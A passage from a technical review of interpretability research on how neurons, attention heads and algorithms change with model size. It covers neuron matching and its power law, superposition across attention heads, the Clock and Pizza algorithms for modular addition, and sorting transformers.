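The fitted exponent is 0.68, and it had settled at about that value by 50 billion tokens. This is the cleanest evidence in the study, but it only covers models up to 410 million parameters. The models also grow in depth as well as width. The 410M model has twice as many layers as the 160M model but is only a third wider. The three smallest models differ in width but all have six layers. Among these, a fourfold increase in width roughly triples the number of matched neurons, so the matched share falls more slowly than in the table as a whole.

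### Rising selectivity, but only in the matched neurons

Dravid and colleagues also asked whether the matched neurons become more selective, responding more cleanly to one thing. For language models, they compared the direction each neuron writes into the residual stream with the output direction of every token. A neuron scores highly if it strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The matched neurons' average score rose with model size, while the other neurons' average stayed near zero.

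For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger models, the share of neurons that passed was higher among matched neurons and lower among the others. To check GPT-5.4's judgment, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

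Both measures are proxies. A neuron that affects few tokens may still respond to several unrelated inputs, and 20 images can miss a neuron's weaker responses. Selective neurons are probably also easier to match, so some gap between the two groups is expected, and the widening of the gap with size is more informative than the gap itself.

A matched neuron can be highly selective. Dravid and colleagues used the activation of one such neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages. It did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

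Larger Pythia models had relatively more matched neurons that respond most strongly to code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues call this specialisation, but it differs from a broad role dividing into narrower ones. A JavaScript neuron may come from a broader "code" neuron or from a mixture that included JavaScript, or it may have no counterpart in the smaller model.

In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons had a match in GPT-2. Zeroing these neurons damaged the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons spread across the layers in the same way. The test covered only one model size, so it doesn't show whether matched neurons become more or less important as models grow.

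### Deriving the power law

To explain why the number of matched neurons grows more slowly than the network, Dravid and colleagues treat neurons as a limited resource. They rank features by importance and assume that importance is proportional to *r*^(−β), where *r* is the feature's rank and β is greater than 1. They also assume that features always outnumber neurons and that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons.

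Each feature has an isolation score, *s*ᵣ. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. At a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The optimal network then maximises

Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where *w*ᵣ is the importance of the feature and κ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns in reading a value from a noisy signal: raising the score from 0 to 1 helps as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The budget is proportional to *N* because each neuron's activation has limited variance on average.

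As with capacity, every feature that receives a positive score must have the same marginal gain:

*w*ᵣ / (1 + *s*ᵣ) = λ

Let *r*₀ be the rank at which the score reaches zero. There, λ equals the feature's importance. Substituting this for λ gives the score of every more important feature:

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

Adding up these scores, with an integral in place of the sum, must use the whole budget:

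κ*N* = *r*₀^β/(β − 1) − β*r*₀/(β − 1) + 1

Because β is greater than 1, the first term dominates in large networks, so *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). If a neuron can be matched only when its feature's score is at least some threshold τ, the last matchable rank is *r*₀ × (1 + τ)^(−1/β). This is a fixed fraction of *r*₀, so the number of matched neurons also grows as *N*^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.67.

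The table shows the scores for β = 2 in two networks, the second with about 4.5 times as many neurons.

| Rank of feature | Score, smaller network | Score, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the number of matchable features only doubles, from 5 to 10. Most of the added budget goes to making already clear features clearer, which is also why the model predicts that matched neurons become more selective. The features beyond *r*₀ remain in superposition across the other neurons.

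The dedicated share falls only if *s*ᵣ has no ceiling. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature can't use more than one dimension, so any further width goes to other features. If the importances follow the same power law and all features have the same kurtosis above 3, their formula gives features up to rank λ^(−1/β) their own dimensions, and features from there up to a fixed multiple of that rank share dimensions. Both limits grow in proportion to the width, so the dedicated share stays constant. Which account is more accurate depends on whether making an already clean neuron cleaner keeps benefiting the network.

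The measured decline favours the version without a ceiling, but not decisively. Dravid and colleagues do not measure β independently, and for any exponent between 0 and 1 there is some β that would fit. In simulations, they built the predicted scores into artificial neurons and recovered the predicted exponents by matching. This shows that the matching method can detect such a pattern if it exists, but not that training produces it. They say that deriving the pattern from training remains to be done.

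Training clearly affects whether the number of matched neurons follows the power law. It does in the image model DINOv2, but in its successor, DINOv3, the number doesn't rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this is because DINOv3's training adds constraints on intermediate representations.

### What an unmatched neuron might be

A neuron can lack a match without being polysemantic. Two training runs might each dedicate a neuron to a different rare feature, and neither neuron would have a counterpart in the other run. If larger models isolate more rare features, this could contribute to the falling share.

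Duplication and splitting can also reduce the number of matches. Suppose one model has a single neuron for French and the other has two near-copies. Each neuron can have only one match, so at least one copy remains unmatched even though both models have a neuron for French. Dravid and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser rule that allows several close counterparts. They found more matches, but the exponents stayed in much the same range, so the strict rule alone is less likely to explain the trend.

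More importantly for the question of splitting, the study compared only models of about the same size, so it doesn't identify the "descendants" of a small model's neurons in a larger one. The Pythia models share training data, so they would allow a test across sizes. Researchers could look for all the neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model that correlate with a given neuron in the 160-million-parameter model, then ablate them separately and together to tell specialisation from duplication.

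### Why small models fail to keep rare tasks

Some neurons in a large model may have no counterpart in a smaller one because the smaller model never retained the feature. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this happens during training, using a toy network that learns a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each with its own features. The set-up rules out superposition, so the network can represent only as many features as its width, and it either keeps or drops each one.

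The best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and the features in each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08. The best network of width 3 therefore keeps only features from the common task. At width 4, it adds the rare task's strongest feature before the common task's fourth.

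A small network might still be expected to learn something each time it sees the rare task. It does, but it soon loses what it learned. Each training step moves the parameters along a gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the current error. Huang and colleagues proved that the common tasks' gradient can't exceed a limit that depends on how much of those tasks the network has yet to explain:

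size of common-task gradient ≤ 2√(largest common-task utility × unexplained common-task signal)

The unexplained part of the common tasks becomes small in a wide network, so training on them no longer changes the parameters much. In a narrow network it stays large, and updates for the common tasks overwrite what the network has just learned from the rare task.

The researchers tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting it in one large batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained part of what they had learned and built on it.

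They then used the open OLMo method to train language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, adding two artificial tasks to the ordinary text. One was to learn a hidden order of 100 tokens, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Training included only half of the possible examples, so accuracy on the rest showed whether a model had learned the rule. Larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller ones did. At a fixed overall frequency, longer gaps between examples made the ordering task harder to learn, as in the toy network.

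The gradient evidence is less clear. Huang and colleagues selected neurons important to the comparison task and measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improves the task. The similarity was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model. A positive similarity would help the task on average, so the interference must come from the large variation between batches. The larger models also had wider residual streams, wider MLPs and more heads, so the experiment can't show that the additional neurons caused the difference in interference.

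Because utility depends on frequency as well as strength, more examples of a task can have the same effect as more width. Two models of the same size could therefore keep different features if their training data differ. Someone comparing a small and a large model from different families may mistake an effect of data for an effect of size. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they share the same training data.

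## Attention heads: how their number decides what they share

In a small enough model, researchers can keep the training data fixed, change only the number of attention heads, and read what each head does from its weights. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, did this for one-layer attention models that perform regression. Their results are easier to interpret than Quirke and Barez's results on addition, because Quirke and Barez had to infer roles from attention patterns and single ablations.

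Each input sequence contains 40 examples, each pairing a list of numbers *x* with an output *y*. The sequence ends with a new list, *x*_q, whose output the model has to predict. Every *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* plus noise. The weights change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them from the examples.

### Why one task needs two heads

After training, two numbers describe each head. The first, ω, determines how attention depends on the similarity between an example and the new list. With a positive ω, the head attends most to similar examples, and with a negative ω, to dissimilar ones. The head averages the examples' outputs using these attention weights and multiplies the result by the second number, μ. If ω is small,

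head output ≈ μ*ȳ* + μω*g*

Here *ȳ* is the average of the examples' outputs, *x̄* is the average list, and *g* is the average of *y* × (*x* − *x̄*)·*x*_q over the examples. The useful part is *g*, which, with the right scaling, is the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from weights of zero. The other part, μ*ȳ*, doesn't depend on the new list.

A second head with both signs reversed outputs −μ*ȳ* + μω*g*. Adding the two outputs cancels the average and doubles the useful part. Suppose *x* is a single number, the examples are *y* = 3 at *x* = 1 and *y* = −1 at *x* = −1, and the new *x* is 1. The best-fitting weight is 2, so the prediction should be 2. A head with ω = 0.1 and μ = 5 outputs about 6, and a head with ω = −0.1 and μ = −5 outputs about −4, so their sum is about 2.

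Ablating the heads in such a pair one at a time would exaggerate how much each contributes. Without the positive head, the prediction is −4, an error of 6. Without the negative head, it is 6, an error of 4. Without both, it is 0, an error of only 2. Most of the damage from removing one head comes from the average that the remaining head adds.

In the trained two-head model, which had five inputs, ω was about ±0.13 and μ about ±3.5. A single head can't cancel the average. The trained single-head model had an ω of 0.52 and a μ of 1.42, so it relied more on the examples closest to the new list, and its predictions were worse.

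Using more than two heads brought no further improvement. In a four-head model trained on the same task, one head was positive, two were negative and one was idle, with both of its numbers close to zero. The two negative heads' values of μ added up to that of the single negative head in the two-head model. He and colleagues showed that only these totals matter, so any division of the negative total among heads works equally well. Whether idle heads appear depends on the random seed. When a model has more heads than a role requires, the number that share the role can vary between models.

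Their theory covers only this single-task case. They derived an approximation of the loss that holds when there are many examples and the weights are small, and used it to explain why training produces values of ω with opposite signs and equal sizes. They also proved that, among models with this structure, the approximate loss is lowest as ω approaches zero, where the prediction matches a gradient descent step. They did not prove this for the true loss, and their results for several tasks are observations.

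### Two tasks and one to four heads

For the two-task experiment, He and colleagues used six inputs and two outputs. The first task depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. Inputs 3 and 4 have the same weights in both tasks. Each task always uses the same inputs, so the model can store this assignment permanently. Each head now has a separate ω for each input and a separate μ for each task, but still only one attention pattern, which both tasks must share.

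| Heads | Learned arrangement | Relation between heads and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ω about 0.50 on inputs 3 and 4, and 0.42 on the others | One compromise for both tasks |
| 2 | A positive and a negative head, with ω about ±0.13 on inputs 3 and 4, and ±0.12 on the others | One pair, with one compromise for both tasks |
| 3 | A positive head, a negative head and a mixed head | Every head serves both tasks |
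| 4 | Two pairs, each using only its own task's inputs | One pair for each task |

With one or two heads, the model gives slightly more weight to the inputs that both tasks need. But inputs 5 and 6, which are irrelevant to the first task, still affect the model's prediction for that task almost as much as the relevant ones.

With four heads, this interference disappears. Two heads ignore inputs 5 and 6 and contribute only to the first task, while the other two ignore inputs 1 and 2 and contribute only to the second. The heads clearly specialise when their number goes from two to four, although each task is handled by a pair of heads instead of a single one.

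The three-head model doesn't have enough heads for two pairs, but it still approximates the separate predictions of the four-head model. One of its heads is negative for the first task and positive for the second. To see how this works, consider a solution built by hand:

| Head | ω, inputs 1–2 | ω, inputs 3–4 | ω, inputs 5–6 | μ, task 1 | μ, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (negative) | 0 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −3 | −6 |
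| 2 (positive) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 (mixed) | −1/9 | 0 | 1/9 | −3 | 3 |

Each μ column adds up to zero, so the averages cancel. An input's effect on a task is the sum of ω × μ over the three heads. For inputs 1 and 2, the effect on the first task is 0 + 6/9 + 3/9 = 1. For inputs 5 and 6, which are irrelevant to this task, it is 3/9 + 0 − 3/9 = 0 because the contributions of heads 1 and 3 cancel. The second task works the same way with the inputs reversed.

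The trained model approximately meets the same conditions. Its third head has the signs shown here, with ω near zero on the shared inputs, and its first two heads also contribute more to one task than the other. This is superposition, and ablating any of the three heads would impair performance on both tasks.

Three heads can separate the tasks but two can't, because the values of μ for each task must add up to zero. With two heads, the two values must be equal in size and opposite in sign, so both tasks get the same mixture of inputs. Three heads allow two independent patterns of values, one for each task. By the same reasoning, *N* tasks need only *N* + 1 heads, as long as ω is small enough for the approximation to hold.

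By this count, four heads could also have mixed the tasks. They may form separate pairs because terms that depend on the square of ω, which the approximation leaves out, cancel within a pair of opposite heads but not in the three-head solution above. He and colleagues did not prove that this cancellation makes training favour pairs.

They also report that the pattern varies between runs when the number of heads is more than two but less than twice the number of tasks, so the mixed head is one possible outcome. They expect superposition throughout this range but present only the case of three heads and two tasks.

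Two heads trained on two tasks do not always compromise between them. He et al. describe earlier work by Chen et al. in which each task got its own head when there were as many heads as tasks. In that study, the tasks shared no inputs and training started from specially chosen weights. Either difference could explain the result.

The experiment also differs from most language models in that every head has full-size matrices, so adding a head adds parameters instead of making the other heads smaller.

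### The skip-trigram model

A pair of cancelling heads was also behind an early misreading of superposition in attention. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had been looking for an attention counterpart to superposition among neurons. They used skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer transformers trained on rules that all begin with the same token, for example:

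- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5

A head that attends to the 0 copies information from that position, which doesn't include the current token needed to choose between 4 and 5. The researchers reasoned that a head could implement only one such rule without error. When they trained models on more rules than the models had heads, each rule was spread across at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and warned against studying heads in isolation.

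Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules with no error. The first head attends to the current token and predicts as if a 0 had occurred earlier, so if the current token is 1, it raises the score of 4. If there is an earlier 0, the second head attends to it and outputs nothing, so the prediction of 4 stands. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and outputs the exact opposite of the first head, so the scores cancel.

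The researchers had counted every rule as a separate role, but the model needed only two operations: predict, and cancel unless there is a 0. It had enough heads for both, so a shortage of heads did not force the rules into superposition. In trained models, each head handles both operations for some of the rules instead of specializing in one. The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the best description, but they did not rule it out.

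In their next toy model, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided the counting problem by fixing the number of roles in advance. They generated five attention operations, each with its own attention pattern and weights for what to copy, and trained a model to reproduce their joint output with two heads. When each operation's copying weights were mostly zero, the five operations formed a regular geometric pattern, much like features in superposition. They tended to see no sign of this pattern when the weights were dense.

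This shows that attention operations can share heads in superposition. However, the model was given the five attention patterns and only had to learn how to mix them, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys. The experiment also limited the model to two heads, so it can't show how often language models have too few heads.

### Roles spread across heads in language models

In a language model, researchers have to learn the list of roles from the model itself. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. Their method, Lorsa, gives the replacement far more heads than the original, but each head writes in only one direction and only a few are active for any token.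 In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at a time.

Many of the small heads looked like narrower versions of known ones, including induction, successor and copy suppression heads. One small head performs induction only for the word "you". He, Wang and colleagues traced it almost equally to two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, which both contribute to induction.

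They did the same for all the small heads in Pythia-160M, counting how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each one's output. Their main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, but the breakdown in their appendix implies about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1/2 |
| 2 | About 1/4 |
| 3 | About 1/8 |
| More than 3 | About 1/8 |

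The threshold also matters. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as spread over two heads, although it depends mostly on one.

A more serious concern is that the spread may come from the replacement. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, and groups of 64 small heads share each pattern. If the small heads divide the layer's output differently from the original model, some of them will draw on several original heads even if no role was spread across those heads. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) points out that methods of this kind, including Lorsa, do not directly test the superposition hypothesis.

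Some of Lorsa's results support this concern. With patterns learned from scratch, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in the original output unexplained. When He, Wang and colleagues fixed the patterns to those of the original heads, the figure rose to 12.4%. This small rise suggests that the original patterns are enough for most of the reconstruction, although it also shows that the learned patterns aren't mere copies. Most of the small heads were also inactive.

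Tracing an output to a head also doesn't measure that head's causal effect. The "you" unit is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7, but when the researchers used path patching to measure each head's effect on induction, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62. These results don't contradict each other, because the unit concerns one word and the scores cover induction in general. Ablating the original heads on text where the "you" unit is active would better test whether the unit depends on both.

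Anthropic's later work avoids part of the problem by keeping the original attention patterns. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first tried a replacement layer with learned patterns but found the results messy (*Progress on Attention*, 2025). They then trained a model with 100,000 features to reproduce the effect of a layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature moves information between positions using a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns.

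To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues compared an unrestricted version with one in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. The researchers present these findings as preliminary and call the comparison a "moderate update" towards superposition.

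The unrestricted version has more freedom, so it should have some advantage, but a factor of two to four is substantial. A feature may still need several heads for reasons other than superposition. If two heads split one role additively, every feature involved in that role will draw on both. Many of the induction features had nearly identical mixtures of heads, so a single role shared by several heads could appear as many spread-out features.

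Roles may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one dictionary on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with separate dictionaries for each layer. The joint dictionary needed about half as many active features for the same error. The two layers must therefore share information, either because they divide a role or because they duplicate it. A method that examines one layer at a time, such as Lorsa, would miss both cases.

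*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) best answers the concern about replacements. It splits a model's own weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Training favours pieces of which only a few are needed for any given input. It also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces preserve the output, even when the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in attention layers usually spanned several heads. Attending to the previous token was one of the behaviours spread across heads in this way.

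This makes it less likely that the spread is only an artefact of replacing the layer. But the pieces still come from a learned decomposition, and the evidence is from one small model. The spread would count as superposition only if the same heads also serve other roles. Kissane and colleagues estimate that most heads in GPT-2 small do several tasks, which makes this plausible, but their estimate comes from a different model and method.

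None of these studies measured whether the spread decreases when a language model has more heads. The regression experiment suggests that it could, once there are enough heads for every role. To test this directly, researchers could train language models that differ only in their number of heads, apply the same decomposition to each model, and ablate the heads that the decomposition links to a role.

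### Interference and the number of heads

A transformer might have many heads so that it can attend to several tokens at once. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that many small heads can be useful even when each token needs to attend to only one other.

In one model, an attention layer has to store a set of relations between items, such as "item 7 attends to item 20", and recover them in any context. The limited resource is the total key dimension, which is the number of heads multiplied by the size of each head's keys. Suppose every item has its own dimension in the residual stream. One head can then give each target a random signature of +1s and −1s, and give each source a query equal to its target's signature. With signatures of length 64, the correct match scores 64, while a wrong one typically scores around 8 above or below zero. The signature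 length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so a single fairly small head is enough.

If there are more items than dimensions, their representations overlap. A query then picks up traces of other items' signatures, and this interference grows with the number of relations the head stores. Dividing the relations among smaller heads reduces the interference in each. This works only if the heads' scores compete, for example because only the largest is used or each head applies a softmax. If the scores were just added, the small heads would be equivalent to one large head.

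For *R* relations among *m* items in a stream of width *d*, Adler proved that the total key dimension must grow at least in proportion to

(*R*/*d*) × log(*m*²/*R*)

and gave constructions that come close to this limit. Widening the residual stream therefore reduces the key dimension needed for the same relations, because the items overlap less. In experiments with single layers, performance rose sharply near the predicted budget. The advantage of multiple heads persisted in a full one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's token representations.

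When each item has one target, the best number of heads in Adler's main model grows in proportion to *m*/*d*, so the number of relations per head grows in proportion to *d*. Even at the best number of heads, each head stores many relations rather than one, and it stores more in a wider model. Whether this counts as packing depends on what the relations have in common, since a single role such as induction can connect many pairs of tokens.

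## When a change of size changes the algorithm

When a model changes size, it can keep its algorithm and rearrange the parts, or it can replace the algorithm. The regression models of He, Pan and colleagues did both. Between two heads and four, the calculation stayed close to a step of gradient descent, and only the way the heads divided it changed. Between one head and two, the calculation itself changed, because a single head had to rely more heavily on the examples closest to the new list. In both cases, an explanation of the small model is wrong about where the larger model does its computation, but it is wrong about what the larger model computes only if the algorithm was replaced.

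### Two ways to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sums like this, with a modulus of 59 instead of 12, and described two algorithms for solving them. Both start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With a modulus of 12, the number 3 sits at 90° and 10 at 300°.

The *Clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles. The total is 390°, or a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs the identity

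cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

and a similar one for the sine. Both involve multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. Each possible answer *c* then gets a logit of cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer.

The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. Here are three pairs that add up to 1:

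| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, since 195° is directly opposite 15°. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. It can do this by doubling the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* achieves this with absolute values, which an MLP can compute without multiplying the inputs together. The logit is roughly

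|cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. It is zero for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, so the network can't distinguish the answers 8 and 10 from this circle alone. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of the sums, and three circles together did so for 91.4%.

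The logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network, so this dependence can be used to tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

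### How width moves the boundary

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

attention used = *α* × learned attention + (1 − *α*) × constant attention

One-layer networks with a low attention rate *α* mostly learned the Pizza, and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. The attention rate that separated the two rose almost linearly with width, in networks between 32 and 512 wide. At an intermediate rate, a wider network could therefore learn the Pizza where a narrower one learned the Clock, although both add perfectly. *The Clock and the Pizza* explains this by noting that a wider MLP can do more, while an attention weight remains a single number at any width. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it separately.

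Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. If so, a change of size may shift the balance between two algorithms in the same network instead of switching the network from one to the other.

Ordinary transformers have an attention rate of 1, so increasing width alone would replace the Clock in them only if the boundary rises to 1. The diagram also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer runs met the strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of the runs with two to four layers. In other networks, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody has worked out how these networks solve the task. Depth may well change the algorithm more than width does, but the study doesn't identify the algorithm that results.

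### Weak and strong universality

If networks trained on identical data can learn different algorithms, the universality hypothesis needs to be stated more carefully. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong form, in which models share specific features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share only the underlying principles and each model implements these somewhat arbitrarily.

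They tested both claims on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task uses a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that can be carried out in succession, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two operations and must name the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed replaces each operation with a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. The simplest one for rearrangements is the sign, a single number that is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign rules out half of the 120 possible answers. A "standard" representation has a different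 4 × 4 matrix for each answer, so it can distinguish all of them. In modular addition, the representations are rotations at different frequencies, which correspond to the different circles in a Clock or Pizza network.

MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, all fitted the algorithm, which supports weak universality. But their representations varied between seeds, which counts against strong universality. In 50 runs on the group of permutations of five objects, networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs even though they had more parameters.

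Variation between runs matters for any count of units. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, 7 neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and 2 were always off. Another run of the same network might learn three representations and divide its neurons among them. Someone who compared that run with a larger network that had learned only two could mistake the difference for an effect of size.

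### One abstract algorithm for modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza look like different algorithms only when examined in too much detail. It proposes that all of these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of breaking a sum into smaller ones. For 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12, the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The sum also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

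A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use an approximate version, in which neurons form clusters, each with its own frequency. A cluster arranges the numbers around a circle in steps of a certain size, and each of its neurons responds to a stretch of neighbouring numbers on that circle. Only the right answer scores highly in every cluster, although no single cluster identifies it clearly.

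How many clusters does this take? Suppose there are *m* clusters with random frequencies, and each adds to the logits a cosine that peaks at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four clusters are enough for a modulus of 59 and six for a modulus of 590. The number therefore grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In trained networks of the Clock, Pizza and MLP designs, the measured number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve closely.

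The *n* in this result is the size of the task, but the size of the network also matters. Neurons in narrow networks often respond to a second frequency as well as their main one, and this becomes rarer as the layers get wider. Depth can have a much larger effect. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, which for a modulus of 59 means 29. Adding a second hidden layer or a learned embedding greatly reduces that number. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. By their account, the abstract algorithm stays the same, so the change counts as a rearrangement, even though most of the first network's features are missing from the second.

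### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including Zhong and colleagues' versions with constant and with fully learned attention. They then examined the inputs to all the neurons in a cluster together, for every pair of numbers.

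The pairs filled a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza algorithm. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point of a circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. A Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published gave the same result. A fourth design, which gives the MLP the two numbers side by side without adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened projection of that surface.

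How similar the networks with constant and learned attention look depends on the measure. Measured by which pair of inputs activates each neuron most, the statistical distance between the two designs was about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the most different pair of designs. On a measure from the original study, which checks whether small changes to either input affect the output in the same way, the distance was 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few neurons in the networks with learned attention respond to the sum of the inputs, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication that the Clock needs. The evidence is strong that the two designs begin in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that they are the same all the way to the output. The study also did not retest how the boundary moves with width.

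The two sides are partly answering different questions. Two networks can share an abstract algorithm but differ in the operations that carry it out and in the frequencies they use. A more abstract description is easier to satisfy. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron with a wave-shaped response meets the conditions of their main theorem about what neurons respond to. Their result is good evidence that modular-addition networks have something in common, but predicting which sums will be hard for a particular network requires knowing whether the logits shrink for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Similarly, Tigges and colleagues report that the algorithm for the names task is stable across Pythia sizes, but this doesn't settle which heads carry it out.

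One remedy is to fix the level of description in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from an explicit program and counts two networks as sharing an interpretation if the program is a causal abstraction of both. In a causal abstraction, each step of the program corresponds to some part of the network, and intervening on that part changes the output as the program predicts. Networks with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and widths from 32 to 2,048 could all share one program in this sense. However, they were trained to match it, so the result shows that an algorithm can stay the same across a large change of size, not that it usually does.

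### Sorting with spare layers and heads

Sorting is a clearer case of replacement because the two solutions behave differently. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 different numbers. One layer is enough for this task, so they studied what a model does with the extra layer.

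Ablating the second layer's attention left accuracy at 100% in some trained models, called single-stage, and reduced it to about zero in the others, called two-stage. In a single-stage model, the first head attends to several numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLPs probably pick the right one. In a two-stage model, the first head supplies a rough upper limit, and the second head searches between the current number and that limit. At typical distances, the second head attended most to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

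The two heads in a two-stage model also specialise to some extent. When the next number is very close, the first layer can often find it alone. When the researchers forced the second head to attend to a different number, the model nearly always predicted that number. Redirecting the first head's direct contribution had almost no effect once the next number was 20 or more away.

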